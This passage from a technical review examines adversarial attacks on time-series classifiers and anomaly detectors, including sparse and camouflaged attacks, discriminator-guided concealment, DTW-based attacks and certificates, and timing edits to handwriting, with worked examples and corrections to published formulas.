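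On UWave, a dataset of gestures with 315 time steps in three channels, they found that a perturbation needed an L2 norm below 0.08 to escape the autoencoder. If the attacker spreads this norm evenly over all 945 values, each can change by only 0.0026. If the attacker alters just one value in fifty, each can change by about 0.018, seven times as much. (Ding and colleagues give lower figures because they divide the norm by the number of values instead of its square root, but the argument survives the correction.) Their attack, BlackTreeS, therefore penalises the number of altered points:

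min over δ of L(x + δ, ỹ) + λ‖δ‖₀, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The formula keeps an L∞ limit, set at 0.3, so BlackTreeS also counts as a norm-bounded attack. It needs only the model's outputs. It divides the series into regions, measures how strongly each affects the output, and subdivides the most influential regions until it reaches single points.

Averaged over five networks on UWave, BlackTreeS produced the attacker's target label for 57.5% of the test series, and the autoencoder detected 14.3% of its attacks. The best of the other black-box attacks succeeded 52.3% of the time, but 91.8% of its attacks were detected. Even with full access to the networks, PGD succeeded only 41.6% of the time, and 59.8% of its attacks were detected. Ranking by success rate alone would hide most of the difference between the two black-box attacks.

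The low detection rate depends on which points the attacker alters, not only on how many. In a control experiment, Ding and colleagues altered the same number of points but chose them at random. The autoencoder then detected 49.8% of the attacks, more than three times as many, and the success rate fell to 27.5%.

An autoencoder responds to a series differently from a person. A person may see a change of 0.3 at an isolated point as a spike, and Pialla and colleagues reject single-point attacks on time series for this reason.

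### Staying close to the original class

Wang and colleagues object to minimising the perturbation at all. The smallest change that fools a model crosses the nearest decision boundary, and this may leave the series in a place where it resembles the wrong class. A slightly larger change in another direction could fool the model and still leave the series looking like a typical member of its own class. They measure this with the Camouflage Coefficient. For a series x\* from class i that the model now assigns to class j, it is

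C(x\*) = (‖x\* − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x\* − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ)

The centre mᵢ is the average of all series in class i, and dᵢ is their average distance from it. Suppose the attacked series is 3 units from the centre of its own class, where the average distance is 4, and 6 units from the centre of the other class, where the average distance is 5. The coefficient is (3/4) / (6/5), or 0.625. A value above 1 means the series is now closer to the wrong class than to its own, relative to the spread of each class, so the model's answer is no longer surprising. Wang and colleagues count such an attack as something of a failure.

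The TSFool attack searches for a series that the recurrent network already misclassifies although it lies deep inside its own class. It then takes a nearby series that the network classifies correctly, moves it towards the first one until it is about to be misclassified, and adds a tiny amount of noise to change the label.

The GunPoint results support the central claim. Boundary Attack, a black-box method that searches for very small perturbations, changed the series by 1.83% of the data's range and had a coefficient of 1.05. TSFool changed them more, by 3.11%, but had a coefficient of 0.68, which means its attacked series stayed closer to their own class.

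The averages over ten UCR datasets are less convincing. Wang and colleagues report average coefficients of 0.815 for TSFool and 0.879 for Boundary Attack, but they leave out each attack's highest and lowest values. Over all ten datasets, the averages are 0.875 for TSFool and 0.865 for Boundary Attack. TSFool's coefficient is above 1 on two of the datasets, and is 1.60 on one of those.

In addition to tests with 65 volunteers, Wang and colleagues ran four anomaly detectors on the attacked series. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, so a low score means the detector did badly. The scores were between 0.25 and 0.38 for PGD, and between 0.05 and 0.12 for TSFool. However, they were also low, between 0.05 and 0.14, for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which keeps the L2 norm small but is not designed for camouflage. PGD uses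 most of its perturbation budget whether or not it needs to, which may be part of why standard attacks are conspicuous. An attack that uses the smallest perturbation it can may therefore already be fairly well hidden from detectors of this kind.

On one dataset of heartbeats, Wang and colleagues retrained one recurrent network on series generated by TSFool and another on series generated by PGD. The two networks ended with similar errors under attack. The error on unaltered series rose during training with PGD but fell in the later stages of training with TSFool. If this holds more widely, training against concealed attacks would avoid some of the usual loss of accuracy on unaltered series.

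### Short, fast changes

Gu and colleagues combine two ideas in an attack called SFAttack. The first is to concentrate on a shapelet, the short stretch of a series that best separates one class from the others. They find it by trying out stretches and measuring how well the distance to each one sorts the training data into classes. The attack takes the gradient of its loss inside the shapelet, ∇L(s), and outside it, ∇L(x̂), scales both to length 1, and adds them with very different weights:

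p = ∇L(s) / ‖∇L(s)‖₂ + 0.1 · ∇L(x̂) / ‖∇L(x̂)‖₂

The second idea is to remove slow changes from the perturbation. SFAttack uses a discrete cosine transform to write the perturbation as a sum of waves, deletes the slowest quarter of them, converts the rest back into a series, and rescales it to restore the L2 norm. Gu and colleagues believe that people easily see a sudden shift in level but mistake rapid oscillation for noise.

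Gu and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets (heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds) and three classifiers. It succeeded 83.7% of the time on average, a rate comparable to the best of six other attacks, with perturbations about 17.4% smaller in L2. When they replaced the shapelets with random stretches on the heartbeat data, the L2 norm rose from 13.25 to 15.28 and the success rate hardly changed. The attack also scored much better than the others on a measure of slow components, but it deletes those components by design. They tested their view of what people notice only with these measures, not with human readers or a trained detector.

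Their criterion contradicts the one that Pialla and colleagues use. In the ten-point example, the raised line scores perfectly on smoothness, but SFAttack's filter would remove the perturbation entirely. The zigzag scores very badly on smoothness but passes through the filter almost unchanged. The smoothness penalty also favours the level shifts that Gu and colleagues consider highly visible, because it counts a jump only once, however long the new level lasts.

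Each team may be right about some signals. Rapid oscillation would probably be hard to notice in a noisy engine recording but obvious on the smooth spectrum of a coffee bean, where a slight change of level might pass for normal variation between samples. A fixed rule about which perturbation shapes go unnoticed is therefore unlikely to suit every signal in a varied archive.

### Training a discriminator to guide the attack

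Sokerin and colleagues use a neural network to learn what distinguishes attacked series from clean ones in each dataset. They first train the target classifier f, then train a discriminator D on clean series labelled 0 and attacked series labelled 1.

A discriminator that has seen only strong attacks will miss weak ones, so it is trained on progressively weaker attacks. For iFGSM, training begins with ten steps of size 0.03, which can move a point by up to 0.3 without clipping, and the discriminator's accuracy is close to 100%. The step size is then cut by 20%, the attack is rerun on the clean series, and the discriminator continues training on the weaker attacks. This repeats for as long as its accuracy stays above 0.9. The step size is 0.0098 after five cuts and 0.0050 after eight. None of these training attacks uses concealment.

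The attack itself comes next. The discriminator no longer changes, and each iFGSM step follows the gradient of a combined score g instead of the classifier's loss alone:

xᵏ⁺¹ = xᵏ + ε · sign(∇ₓ g(xᵏ)), with g(x) = L_target(f(x), y) − α log D(x)

D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x has been attacked. As it falls from 0.9 to 0.1, −log D(x) rises from 0.11 to 2.30, so a higher g means a worse classification, a lower estimated probability of attack, or both. The weight α determines how much concealment contributes to g.

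Suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss at one point of the series is +0.5 and the gradient of −log D(x) is −0.2. With α = 1 the sum is +0.3, and the point moves up by ε. With α = 10 the sum is −1.5, and the point moves down by ε. The discriminator affects the direction of each step but not its length. It can make an attack less conspicuous by changing which points move up and which move down, or by making some points reverse direction and end closer to their original values.

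A second version needs no α. It replaces the sum with the harmonic mean of the two terms, a = L_target(f(x), y) and b = −log D(x):

g = 2ab / (a + b + γ)

The tiny constant γ only prevents division by zero. A harmonic mean is low whenever either term is low. Its gradient weights the classifier's gradient in proportion to b² and the discriminator's in proportion to a². If the classifier is badly wrong (a = 2) but the discriminator detects the attack with high confidence (b = 0.1), the discriminator's gradient has 400 times the weight. The attack therefore works mainly on whichever model it has fooled less. Sokerin and colleagues tried a third rule, which combines the gradients geometrically, but on the one dataset where they compared all three, it did poorly against every architecture except the recurrent one.

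### What the discriminator term gained

Sokerin and colleagues use three scores, all of which are higher for better attacks. Efficiency is 1 minus the classifier's F1 score on the attacked series, and Concealability is 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score. Successfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, so an attack with an Efficiency of 0.9 and a Concealability of 0.1 has a Successfulness of only 0.18.

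The experiments covered six two-class UCR datasets: Coffee, Strawberry, PowerCons, FreezerRegularTrain and two versions of GunPoint. On each dataset, the team attacked a convolutional network, a recurrent network, a state-space model and a transformer. The discriminator normally had the same architecture as the model under attack. For every attack, the team searched over settings and numbers of steps and kept the combination with the highest Successfulness. Plain and concealed iFGSM had to run for at least 40 steps unless Efficiency passed 0.9 sooner. Without this rule, the search could have selected an attack that stopped after one step, with a change too small for any discriminator to detect.

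The table shows the means over all 24 combinations of dataset and architecture. Successfulness is averaged separately, so it does not equal the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability | Successfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iFGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| Smooth attack (SGM) | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| iFGSM with discriminator, sum | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |
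| iFGSM with discriminator, harmonic | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

Plain iFGSM fools the classifier most often, but the discriminator usually detects it. The smooth attack is much harder to detect but has much lower Efficiency. The harmonic attack is even harder to detect, and its Efficiency is only 0.042 below that of plain iFGSM. Testers would rank plain iFGSM first if they counted only the classifier's errors, but last if they also counted detection.

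The gain varies between datasets. On Strawberry, plain iFGSM never scored above 0.12 for Successfulness, while the harmonic version scored between 0.745 and 0.965. On FreezerRegularTrain, the plain attack on the convolutional network already scored 0.996, which left almost no room for improvement. The sum version beat the smooth attack in 18 of the 24 combinations, tied in one and lost in five.

The search tried 24 combinations of ε and α for the sum version but only four values of ε for plain iFGSM, which gave the sum version an advantage. This cannot explain the whole gain, because the harmonic version has no α and did equally well. Two limitations matter more. The discriminator that guides the attack also scores it, and iFGSM has no projection, so the step size determines how far a point can move. Forty steps of 0.05 can move a point by 2.0, but forty steps of 0.005 can move it by only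 0.2. The winning plain and concealed attacks may therefore have perturbations of different norms, so it is unclear how much of the concealment comes from a better pattern and how much from a smaller change.

PGD provides a partial check, because it projects each step back into an L∞ ball. Averaged over the 24 published values, its Successfulness was 0.28 without the discriminator term and 0.67 with the sum version. But the search could again give the two attacks different radii, from 0.05 to 1. A comparison at equal radii would show whether the discriminator improves the pattern itself. People who prefer norm budgets could also use it to measure how many of the successful attacks inside a given ball are hard to detect.

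The method did poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that moves one point at a time up or down and keeps the change if the model's confidence in the right label falls. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that these random changes leave no regular pattern for a discriminator to learn, so the discriminator can do little to guide the attack. SimBA also needed very many steps against some models. BlackTreeS shows that a black-box attacker can still avoid detection by an autoencoder, but the attacker would need a different method from the one that works for iFGSM.

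Concealment has not become the standard test, even for researchers who helped develop it. Sokerin and Zaytsev, who worked on the discriminator method, also co-wrote GENADA (Baronov et al., 2026), which trains a network to generate perturbations quickly and limits them with an ordinary L∞ budget of 0.3 to 0.4. Baronov and colleagues report that FGSM and iFGSM often left visible high-frequency traces. Their own perturbations were sometimes smoother than iFGSM's and sometimes easier to see, and they suggest adding a discriminator in future work.

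## The case for distances and constraints made for time series

Researchers can search a norm ball and prove results about it, but a norm compares each point only with the point at the same time step. A third group wants to keep an explicit set of allowed changes but measure them in a way that suits signals. Some replace the norm with a distance that tolerates small delays. Others limit how far an attack may change a series' summary statistics, or let the attacker edit only the timing. A team at CERN derives its set of allowed changes from the noise of its instruments.

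### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns two series before it compares them. An alignment pairs every point of one series with at least one point of the other. It starts by pairing the two first points, ends by pairing the two last points and never goes back in time, but it may pair one point with several. Its cost is the sum of the squared differences over all pairs, and the DTW distance is the root of the lowest cost:

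DTW(x, x′) = min over alignments π of √( Σ over (i, j) in π of (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)² )

A computer does not have to try every alignment. It fills in a table in which C(i, j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i points of x with the first j points of x′:

C(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)² + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }

The last cell, C(T, T), is the squared distance. The table has T² cells, so a series twice as long takes four times the computation.

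If the spike in (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) moves one step later, the series becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The two series differ by 1 at two time steps, so their L2 distance is √2, or 1.41. DTW pairs the second 0 of the original with the second and third 0s of the new series, the spike with the spike, and the last two 0s of the original with the last 0 of the new series. Every pair matches exactly, so the DTW distance is 0 despite the delay. If the spike also grows to 1.5, the L2 distance is 1.80 and the DTW distance is 0.5, because DTW still counts the change in height.

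Two different series can have a dynamic time warping (DTW) distance of 0, which is impossible with a norm. DTW also violates the triangle inequality, so x can be close to y, and y close to z, while x is far from z. Many users add a window w, which lets point i pair only with points between i − w and i + w.

### Why the DTW ball is larger

One possible alignment pairs each point with its counterpart at the same time step, and its squared differences sum to the squared L2 distance. DTW uses the alignment with the smallest sum, so it never exceeds the L2 distance. Every series in an L2 ball of radius δ is therefore in the DTW ball of radius δ. The reverse is false, because the delayed spike lies in every DTW ball around the original but outside every L2 ball with a radius below 1.41.

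Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) prove this containment in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, but they leave out the square root and so compare DTW cost with squared L2 distance. Their conclusion that a network may resist all L2 attacks and still fail on a warped series follows directly from the theorem.

They also argue that DTW is better than L2 at keeping an attacked series in its original class. In WISDM, a dataset of human movements, they found series from different classes that were an L2 distance of 2 or less apart, while FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series. On SyntheticControl, the classes formed clearer clusters when plotted by DTW distance than by L2 distance.

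The theorem does not support this second argument. If the L2 ball of radius δ contains a series from another class, so does the DTW ball of radius δ, because it contains the whole L2 ball. A DTW budget can preserve labels better only if it is smaller than the L2 budget it replaces, and the theorem does not guarantee that this smaller DTW ball still contains the L2 ball.

A small DTW distance also does not reliably indicate that two series belong to the same class. Belkhouja and colleagues tested a classifier that gives each series the label of its nearest neighbour under DTW. Its accuracy on Epilepsy was 56%, compared with 95% for a convolutional network. The figures were 85% and 94% on ERing, and 38% and 40% on AtrialFibrillation. The AtrialFibrillation result is weak evidence against DTW, since the network did hardly better, but the gap on Epilepsy is large.

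### Attacking along a random alignment

An attacker who wants to stay close to the original in DTW would normally have to recompute the alignment at every gradient step, and an attack may take thousands of steps. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid this by drawing one alignment P at random and keeping it. Their attack, DTW-AR, uses gradient descent to minimise

L_label(x′) + α₁ · dist_P(x, x′) − α₂ · dist_diag(x, x′)

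The first term falls as the network's output moves towards the wrong label the attacker wants. The second is the distance under alignment P, and the third is the distance when points at the same time step are paired. The third term is subtracted, which favours series that are far from the original in L2. DTW uses the alignment with the smallest distance, so if the distance under P is within the budget, the DTW distance is too. Computing the distance under P takes time proportional to T, compared with T² for DTW.

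Different random alignments also produce different attacks on the same series. Across five datasets, between 87% and 99% of the attacks on a series differed from all the others by at least a threshold L2 distance, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. A defender can use this variety in adversarial training.

With full access to a convolutional network, DTW-AR produced every target label for every series. The attacks also transferred to a recurrent network, where they succeeded 89% of the time on Epilepsy, and 75% after the network had trained on PGD attacks. Across all five datasets, PGD training lowered the success rate by only 4 to 14 percentage points, which fits the claim about blind spots. However, DTW-AR penalises the DTW cost without enforcing a fixed limit, so these rates do not measure robustness at any one budget.

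Training on DTW-AR attacks, which search for the worst case, worked much better than training on randomly warped copies. On Epilepsy, the network trained on DTW-AR classified 96% of attacked series correctly, compared with 26% for the one trained on random warps. Some of the results look too good, though, because the DTW-AR network did better on attacked series than on clean ones. It classified 82% of attacked series and 42% of clean ones correctly on AtrialFibrillation, and 96% and 75% on Heartbeat. The network has probably learned to use traces that the attack leaves in the series, and a different attack might not leave them.

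### Limits on summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, start from the fact that analysts often describe a signal by its statistics. Their framework, TSA-STAT, allows any attacked series whose statistics Sᵢ stay near those of the original:

|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for every chosen statistic i

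When a series has several channels, the limit applies to the channel that changes most. The team started with nine statistics and kept those that an optimiser could hold close to their original values. They settled on the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness, which describes the asymmetry of the distribution of values, or kurtosis, which describes its tails.

None of these statistics depends on the order of the values. Moving the spike in (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) leaves them all unchanged, which a defender might want, but so does playing a heartbeat trace backwards or shuffling all its points. The original nine included autocorrelation, which does depend on order, but the team dropped it. The root mean square is redundant, because its square is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. Limits on these statistics are far too loose to define an acceptable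 change to a signal, because a defender who had to withstand every change they allow would have to withstand shuffled heartbeats.

TSA-STAT does not search for a perturbation directly. It looks for the coefficients of a polynomial, with separate coefficients at each time step:

x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

A polynomial attack with a₀ = 0, a₁ = 1.1 and a₂ = 0 at some time step raises a reading of 2 by 0.2 and lowers a reading of −1 by 0.1. A fixed additive perturbation would change both by the same amount. Belkhouja and Doppa prove that polynomials allow more attacks than additive perturbations, but this holds only when the attacker applies one rule to many series. For a single series x, any altered version x′ is also x plus some perturbation, so the polynomial adds nothing. The polynomial does help an attacker who has to prepare the attack in advance and cannot consult the model for each new recording.

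The attack finds the coefficients by minimising the sum of a classification loss and the changes in the statistics. On two human-activity datasets, it produced the target label at least 70% of the time in most settings. Transfer to a recurrent network ranged from 89% on CBF to 5.7% on CharacterTrajectories. Adversarial training with TSA-STAT raised one network's accuracy on unaltered SyntheticControl series from 90% to 97%, while training with FGSM, PGD or the Carlini and Wagner attack tended to lower accuracy. This suggests that the series TSA-STAT generated often kept their true labels, even though its limits did not require it.

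### The TSA-STAT certificate

The certificate compares the network's answers under two Gaussian noise distributions with the same covariance. One has mean 0 and the other has mean μ, which shifts each channel. The proof uses the Rényi divergence, a generalisation of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to measure how much two distributions differ. For the most common label to change, the divergence between the two sets of answers must reach a threshold that depends on how far the most common label leads the second. That divergence cannot exceed the divergence between the two noise distributions, so if the noise divergence is below the threshold, the most common label stays the same.

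This theorem covers only a constant shift in each channel, and only the network's most common prediction under noise. Belkhouja and Doppa extend it to any series whose mean is within the certified distance δ of the original mean. This extension cannot be right, because every z-normalised series has a mean of 0, so a single certificate would require the network to give all of them the same label.

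The formula also contains an error. The divergence should be proportional to the squared shift divided by the noise variance, because more noise makes a given shift harder to detect, but the published lemma multiplies by the covariance. For uncorrelated noise with a variance of 0.1, a value the team used, this error alone makes the certified shift ten times too large. Their report that about 28% of WISDM test series have a certified bound of at least 1 is therefore unreliable, even for constant shifts.

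### From an L2 certificate to a DTW certificate

*Fortifying Time Series*, by Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, takes a more cautious approach, starting from L2 randomised smoothing. Let f(x) be the anomaly detector's score for a stretch of a series, γ its alarm threshold and σ the standard deviation of the added noise. The smoothed detector removes some of the noise from each noisy copy, scores it and takes the median of the scores rather than a vote.

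If an attacker moves the input by an L2 distance of at most r, the new median lies between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original scores. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. No attack within that distance can suppress the alarm if the 16th percentile is above the threshold, or cause a false alarm if the 84th is at or below it. The certified L2 radius is the largest r for which the lower percentile is still above the threshold or the upper one is still at or below it.

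To convert r into a DTW radius, Liu and colleagues need to know how small the DTW distance can be for a series outside the L2 ball. They use the Keogh lower bound, which begins with an envelope around x:

Uᵢ = max(xᵢ₋w, …, xᵢ₊w) and Lᵢ = min(xᵢ₋w, …, xᵢ₊w)

Within the window, DTW has to pair x′ᵢ with some value of x between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. If x′ᵢ is above Uᵢ or below Lᵢ, the pair contributes at least the squared distance from x′ᵢ to the envelope to DTW's sum. The bound is the square root of the sum of these squared distances over all time steps, so it never exceeds the DTW distance.

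An attacker can therefore move each point some distance without raising the bound. Liu and colleagues call this distance the slack, Δᵢ = max(Uᵢ − xᵢ, xᵢ − Lᵢ). R = √(ΣΔᵢ²) is the L2 norm of a perturbation that uses all the slack, and M is the largest single slack. If r ≤ R, a perturbation of norm r fits inside the envelope, so the Keogh bound can be 0 and the method certifies nothing.

If r > R, part of the perturbation has to leave the envelope. The proof uses up all the slack and then moves the point with the largest slack a further distance e outside:

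(R² − M²) + (M + e)² = r²

The first bracket is the squared movement of all the other points. Solving for e gives the published certificate:

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and e = 0 otherwise

A series that varies little within the window is easier to certify because stretching or delaying it hardly changes any value. Its slack is small, so R is small and most of the L2 radius is left over. If a series has a steep edge or a spike, a short delay changes several values a lot, and R can use up the entire radius.

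### An error in the formula

The proof assumes that the Keogh bound is smallest when only one point leaves the envelope, but spreading the excess over all the points in proportion to their slack makes it smaller. With four points that each have a slack of 1, R = 2 and M = 1, and for r = 3 the published formula gives e = √6 − 1, or 1.45. If every point moves 1.5 instead, the perturbation still has norm 3, but each point is only 0.5 outside the envelope and the Keogh bound is √(4 × 0.25) = 1. By the triangle inequality, the smallest possible value is always r − R, and the published e is larger unless only one point has any slack.

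The error can make the guarantee false. For a series of 50 points that alternates between 0 and 0.1, with an L2 radius of 0.77, the formula gives a DTW radius of 0.22. A second series starts the alternation one step later and goes 0.01 beyond the original's extremes, giving 0.11, −0.01, 0.11 and so on. Its DTW distance from the original is only 0.17, but its L2 distance is 0.78, so it lies outside the region where the smoothed detector's answer is certain. The corrected radius, r − R, is 0.06.

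The correction changes the size of the certified radii but not which inputs have one, since both formulas give 0 when r ≤ R. Some of the reported radii are also puzzlingly large. With the stated defaults of 1,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, r cannot exceed about 1.23 even if all the copies agree. A DTW radius calculated from r cannot be larger than r, yet the largest radii reported for three datasets are above 2.2.

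This limit on r also shows how smooth a series has to be. For one channel and 50 time steps, R stays below 1.23 only if the typical slack is below about 0.17. Liu and colleagues used w = 4, so the series has to be almost flat over most nine-step stretches. With the COUTA detector, 69% of inputs from the single-channel dataset UCR-1 received a non-zero radius, compared with 15% from NIPS-TS-SWAN, which has 38 channels. On a dataset of server measurements, widening the window from 2 to 10 steps reduced the share from 83% to 71%.

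Even with the correct formula, the DTW certificate does not cover any series that the L2 certificate misses, because the derivation sets e so that the whole DTW ball fits inside the L2 ball of radius r. The DTW certificate is still useful for showing an operator how much warping the L2 guarantee already covers.

### Detectors under a DTW attack

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA using Belkhouja and colleagues' method with a DTW budget of 1.0. The table shows F1 scores (higher is better). The last two columns show the certified DTW radii from a separate run on unattacked data.

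| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Norm-certified, attacked | DTW-certified, attacked | Mean radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 | 0.177 | 0.413 |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 | 0.057 | 0.534 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 | 0.083 | 0.386 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 | 0.070 | 0.359 |

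The DTW-certified detector did best on all four datasets. On UCR-1 it scored higher under attack than the undefended detector did without one. But the attack's budget is far larger than the mean certified radii and exceeds even the largest radius on each dataset, so the certificates don't guarantee these gains. The gains were measured against one attack, and a better attack with the same budget could reduce them.

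The DTW formula cannot have caused the gains either. The detector calculates its radius after scoring the input, and the radius does not affect whether the detector raises an alarm. The differences between the two certified detectors must come from how they add noise, remove it and combine the scores. A fair test of the formula would use the same smoothed detector with both certificates and compare their guarantees.

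On MSL, the gain of 0.112 over the norm-certified detector may partly be chance, because the DTW-certified detector scored higher under attack (0.784) than in the separate unattacked run (0.706). The gain of 0.187 on UCR-1 is more convincing, because the detector scored almost the same with an attack (0.948) as without one (0.949).

The scores also use point adjustment, which counts every point in an anomaly as found if the detector flags at least one of them. An attack that hides 99 of 100 flagged points in an anomaly therefore does not lower the number of points counted as found. Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and colleagues describe such adjustments as heuristic in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detector*. All the detectors in the table benefit from the same rule, but it may hide much of the damage an attack does.

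### Edits to timing

An attacker can also change the timing without calculating a distance. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, attack networks that recognise characters from the path of a pen tip. The input is a list of pen positions, and the attack only inserts and deletes positions.

In each round, the attack estimates how strongly each time step supports the correct label. It deletes the interior point with the strongest support and inserts a new point halfway between the two neighbours with the weakest, so the number of points stays the same. The rounds continue until the network makes an error or the attack reaches a set limit. Deleting a point on a straight stroke does not change the drawn line, because the line between the point's neighbours already passes through it.

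The choice of distance matters a lot for these edits. Suppose a pen moves along a line through positions 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 49. The attacker deletes position 1 and inserts 48.5 near the end. Almost every later point arrives one step early, so the L2 distance is 6.9. DTW realigns the shifted points, so only the missing point and the extra one add to the distance, which is √(1 + 0.25), or 1.1. A longer gap between the two edits would increase the L2 distance but leave the DTW distance unchanged.

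Tamura and colleagues built the attacks on a small convolutional network and then tried each attack once on other networks. On handwritten digits, timing edits lowered a transformer's accuracy from 98.2% to 68.8%, while PGD lowered it only to 92.0% and the Carlini and Wagner attack to 97.1%. On a set of 3,755 Chinese characters, timing edits reduced the transformer's accuracy from 96.3% to 47.9%, and none of the seven additive attacks brought it below 90%. But timing edits did the least damage of the three on the network used to build the attacks, where accuracy on digits was 25.5% under timing edits, 12.4% under PGD and 0.69% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. Someone who tested only with full access to the network would conclude that timing edits were the weaker threat.

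The edited characters also looked closer to the originals than those from FGSM or PGD, as measured by an image similarity score where 1 means identical. On digits, the timing edits scored 0.746, while FGSM, PGD and their variants scored below 0.58. Some characters needed only one deletion and one insertion to change the label. Tamura and colleagues have not yet asked people to judge the characters.

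A limit on the number of edits also defines an explicit set of altered series, and when the limit is small, a defender can check every series in the set. A series of 50 points has 49 places to insert a point and 48 interior points to delete, so one round of one insertion and one deletion has 2,352 possible results. A computer can run a small network on all of them and determine exactly whether any causes an error. Two rounds give more than five million combinations, so a search or a proof becomes necessary.

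### When timing carries the meaning

All this assumes that a change in timing does not change the correct answer. *Warping Resilient Robust Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series* (S and Bhadra, 2025) builds this assumption into a detector with a module that removes warping as a distortion. It reports F1 scores up to 7% better than the best of eight alternatives. The assumption is reasonable for a gesture, which means the same thing whether someone makes it quickly or slowly.

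Dynamic time warping (DTW) distance fails for heart rhythm. Suppose a trace has readings every 0.1 seconds and is flat except for identical spikes at steps 5, 15, 25 and 35, so the beats are one second apart. Moving the two middle spikes to steps 13 and 27 makes the intervals 0.8, 1.4 and 0.8 seconds. The DTW distance between the two traces is 0, even with a window of only two steps, yet irregular intervals are one of the main signs doctors use to recognise atrial fibrillation. A detector that is robust within any positive DTW radius of the first trace must give both traces the same answer. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with norm balls, but here it arises at a distance of 0, so reducing the budget does not help.

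The certificate from *Fortifying Time Series* would not give this false assurance. With w = 4 and spikes of height 1, the slack is 1 at nine steps around each of the four beats, so R = 6 and the radius is 0. An attack on rhythm is harder to rule out in adversarial training. A network trained to ignore all warps that produce only a small distance could learn to ignore the irregularity it should report.

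Belkhouja and colleagues acknowledge that the task determines which changes should leave the label unchanged. They also found that extreme alignments, which pair a few points of one series with very many of the other, produced attacks that no longer resembled the original. They exclude those alignments, which implies that a small DTW distance does not by itself ensure that an attack resembles the original.

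A narrow window is a more precise remedy, but its width needs to be set in seconds rather than steps, because four steps are 16 milliseconds in an electrocardiogram with 250 readings a second and four hours in an hourly record of electricity use. With a limit of 16 milliseconds, the interval between two beats can change by at most 32 milliseconds, which would rule out the irregular trace above. But doctors also measure the width of each beat's main spike and usually consider 120 milliseconds or more abnormal, so a change of 32 milliseconds could still turn a normal reading into an abnormal one.

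## Whether a small norm hides a change from people and detectors

Suppose an attacker moves every point of a z-normalised series up or down by 0.1, choosing each direction at random. In a flat stretch with a local standard deviation of 0.02, the standard deviation rises to √(0.02² + 0.1²), or about 0.10, five times what it was. In an active stretch with a standard deviation of 0.50, it rises only to √(0.50² + 0.1²), or 0.51. The same budget makes the flat stretch look rough but barely changes how the active one looks.

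A change with a small enough norm is invisible to anyone reading a plot. If a chart is 500 pixels high and spans five standard deviations, a change of 0.01 moves the line by one pixel. But a change of 0.1, the budget that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues took from image research, moves it by ten pixels. Only a test can show whether anyone notices a change of that size, and researchers have run such tests with both trained detectors and people.

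### Measures of irregularity

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector for FGSM and BIM attacks. The researchers had observed that attacked series look chaotic, so they used two measures of irregularity from the study of chaotic systems.

Sample entropy measures how reliably a series repeats itself. The calculation compares all stretches of w consecutive readings. Two stretches match if every pair of corresponding readings differs by less than a tolerance r. Let B be the number of matching pairs, and let A be the number of pairs that match when each stretch is one reading longer. Then

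SE = −log(A / B)

If nearly all matching stretches go on matching, A/B is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0. The usual tolerance is 0.2 standard deviations. An attacker who can change each z-normalised reading by up to 0.1 can move two readings 0.2 further apart, which is as much as the whole tolerance. Suppose the readings in matching stretches of a very regular series always differ by 0.05. If the attacker randomly adds or subtracts 0.1 at each reading, half of these differences stay at 0.05, a quarter become 0.15 and a quarter become 0.25. Only 0.25 exceeds the tolerance, so each extra reading has a 75% chance of continuing the match. The entropy rises from 0 to −log(0.75), or about 0.29.

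Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) starts by subtracting the mean from every reading and keeping a running total, x̃. It then cuts the total into windows of w points, fits a straight line x̂ in each window, and measures how far the total strays from the lines:

F(w) = √( (1/T) Σ (x̃ₜ − x̂ₜ)² )

F(3), the value of F for windows of three points, depends only on the jump between the second and third readings in each window. It equals the root mean square of those jumps divided by √18. Random changes of ±0.1 raise F(3) from 0 to 0.033 in a flat series, but only from 0.118 to 0.122 in a series that rises or falls by 0.5 at every step.

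Abdu-Aguye and colleagues computed both measures for clean series and used them to train a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region its training examples occupy and flags anything outside it, so training required no attacked series. The detector was up to 97% accurate on some UCR datasets. *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023) later replaced the two measures with features of recurrence plots, which mark the pairs of times at which a series has similar values. It also added PGD and a fourth gradient attack to the tests, which used all 85 datasets in the 2015 archive. The new detector outperformed earlier detectors and ran 3.65 times as fast on average.

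### Different detection rates at the same budget

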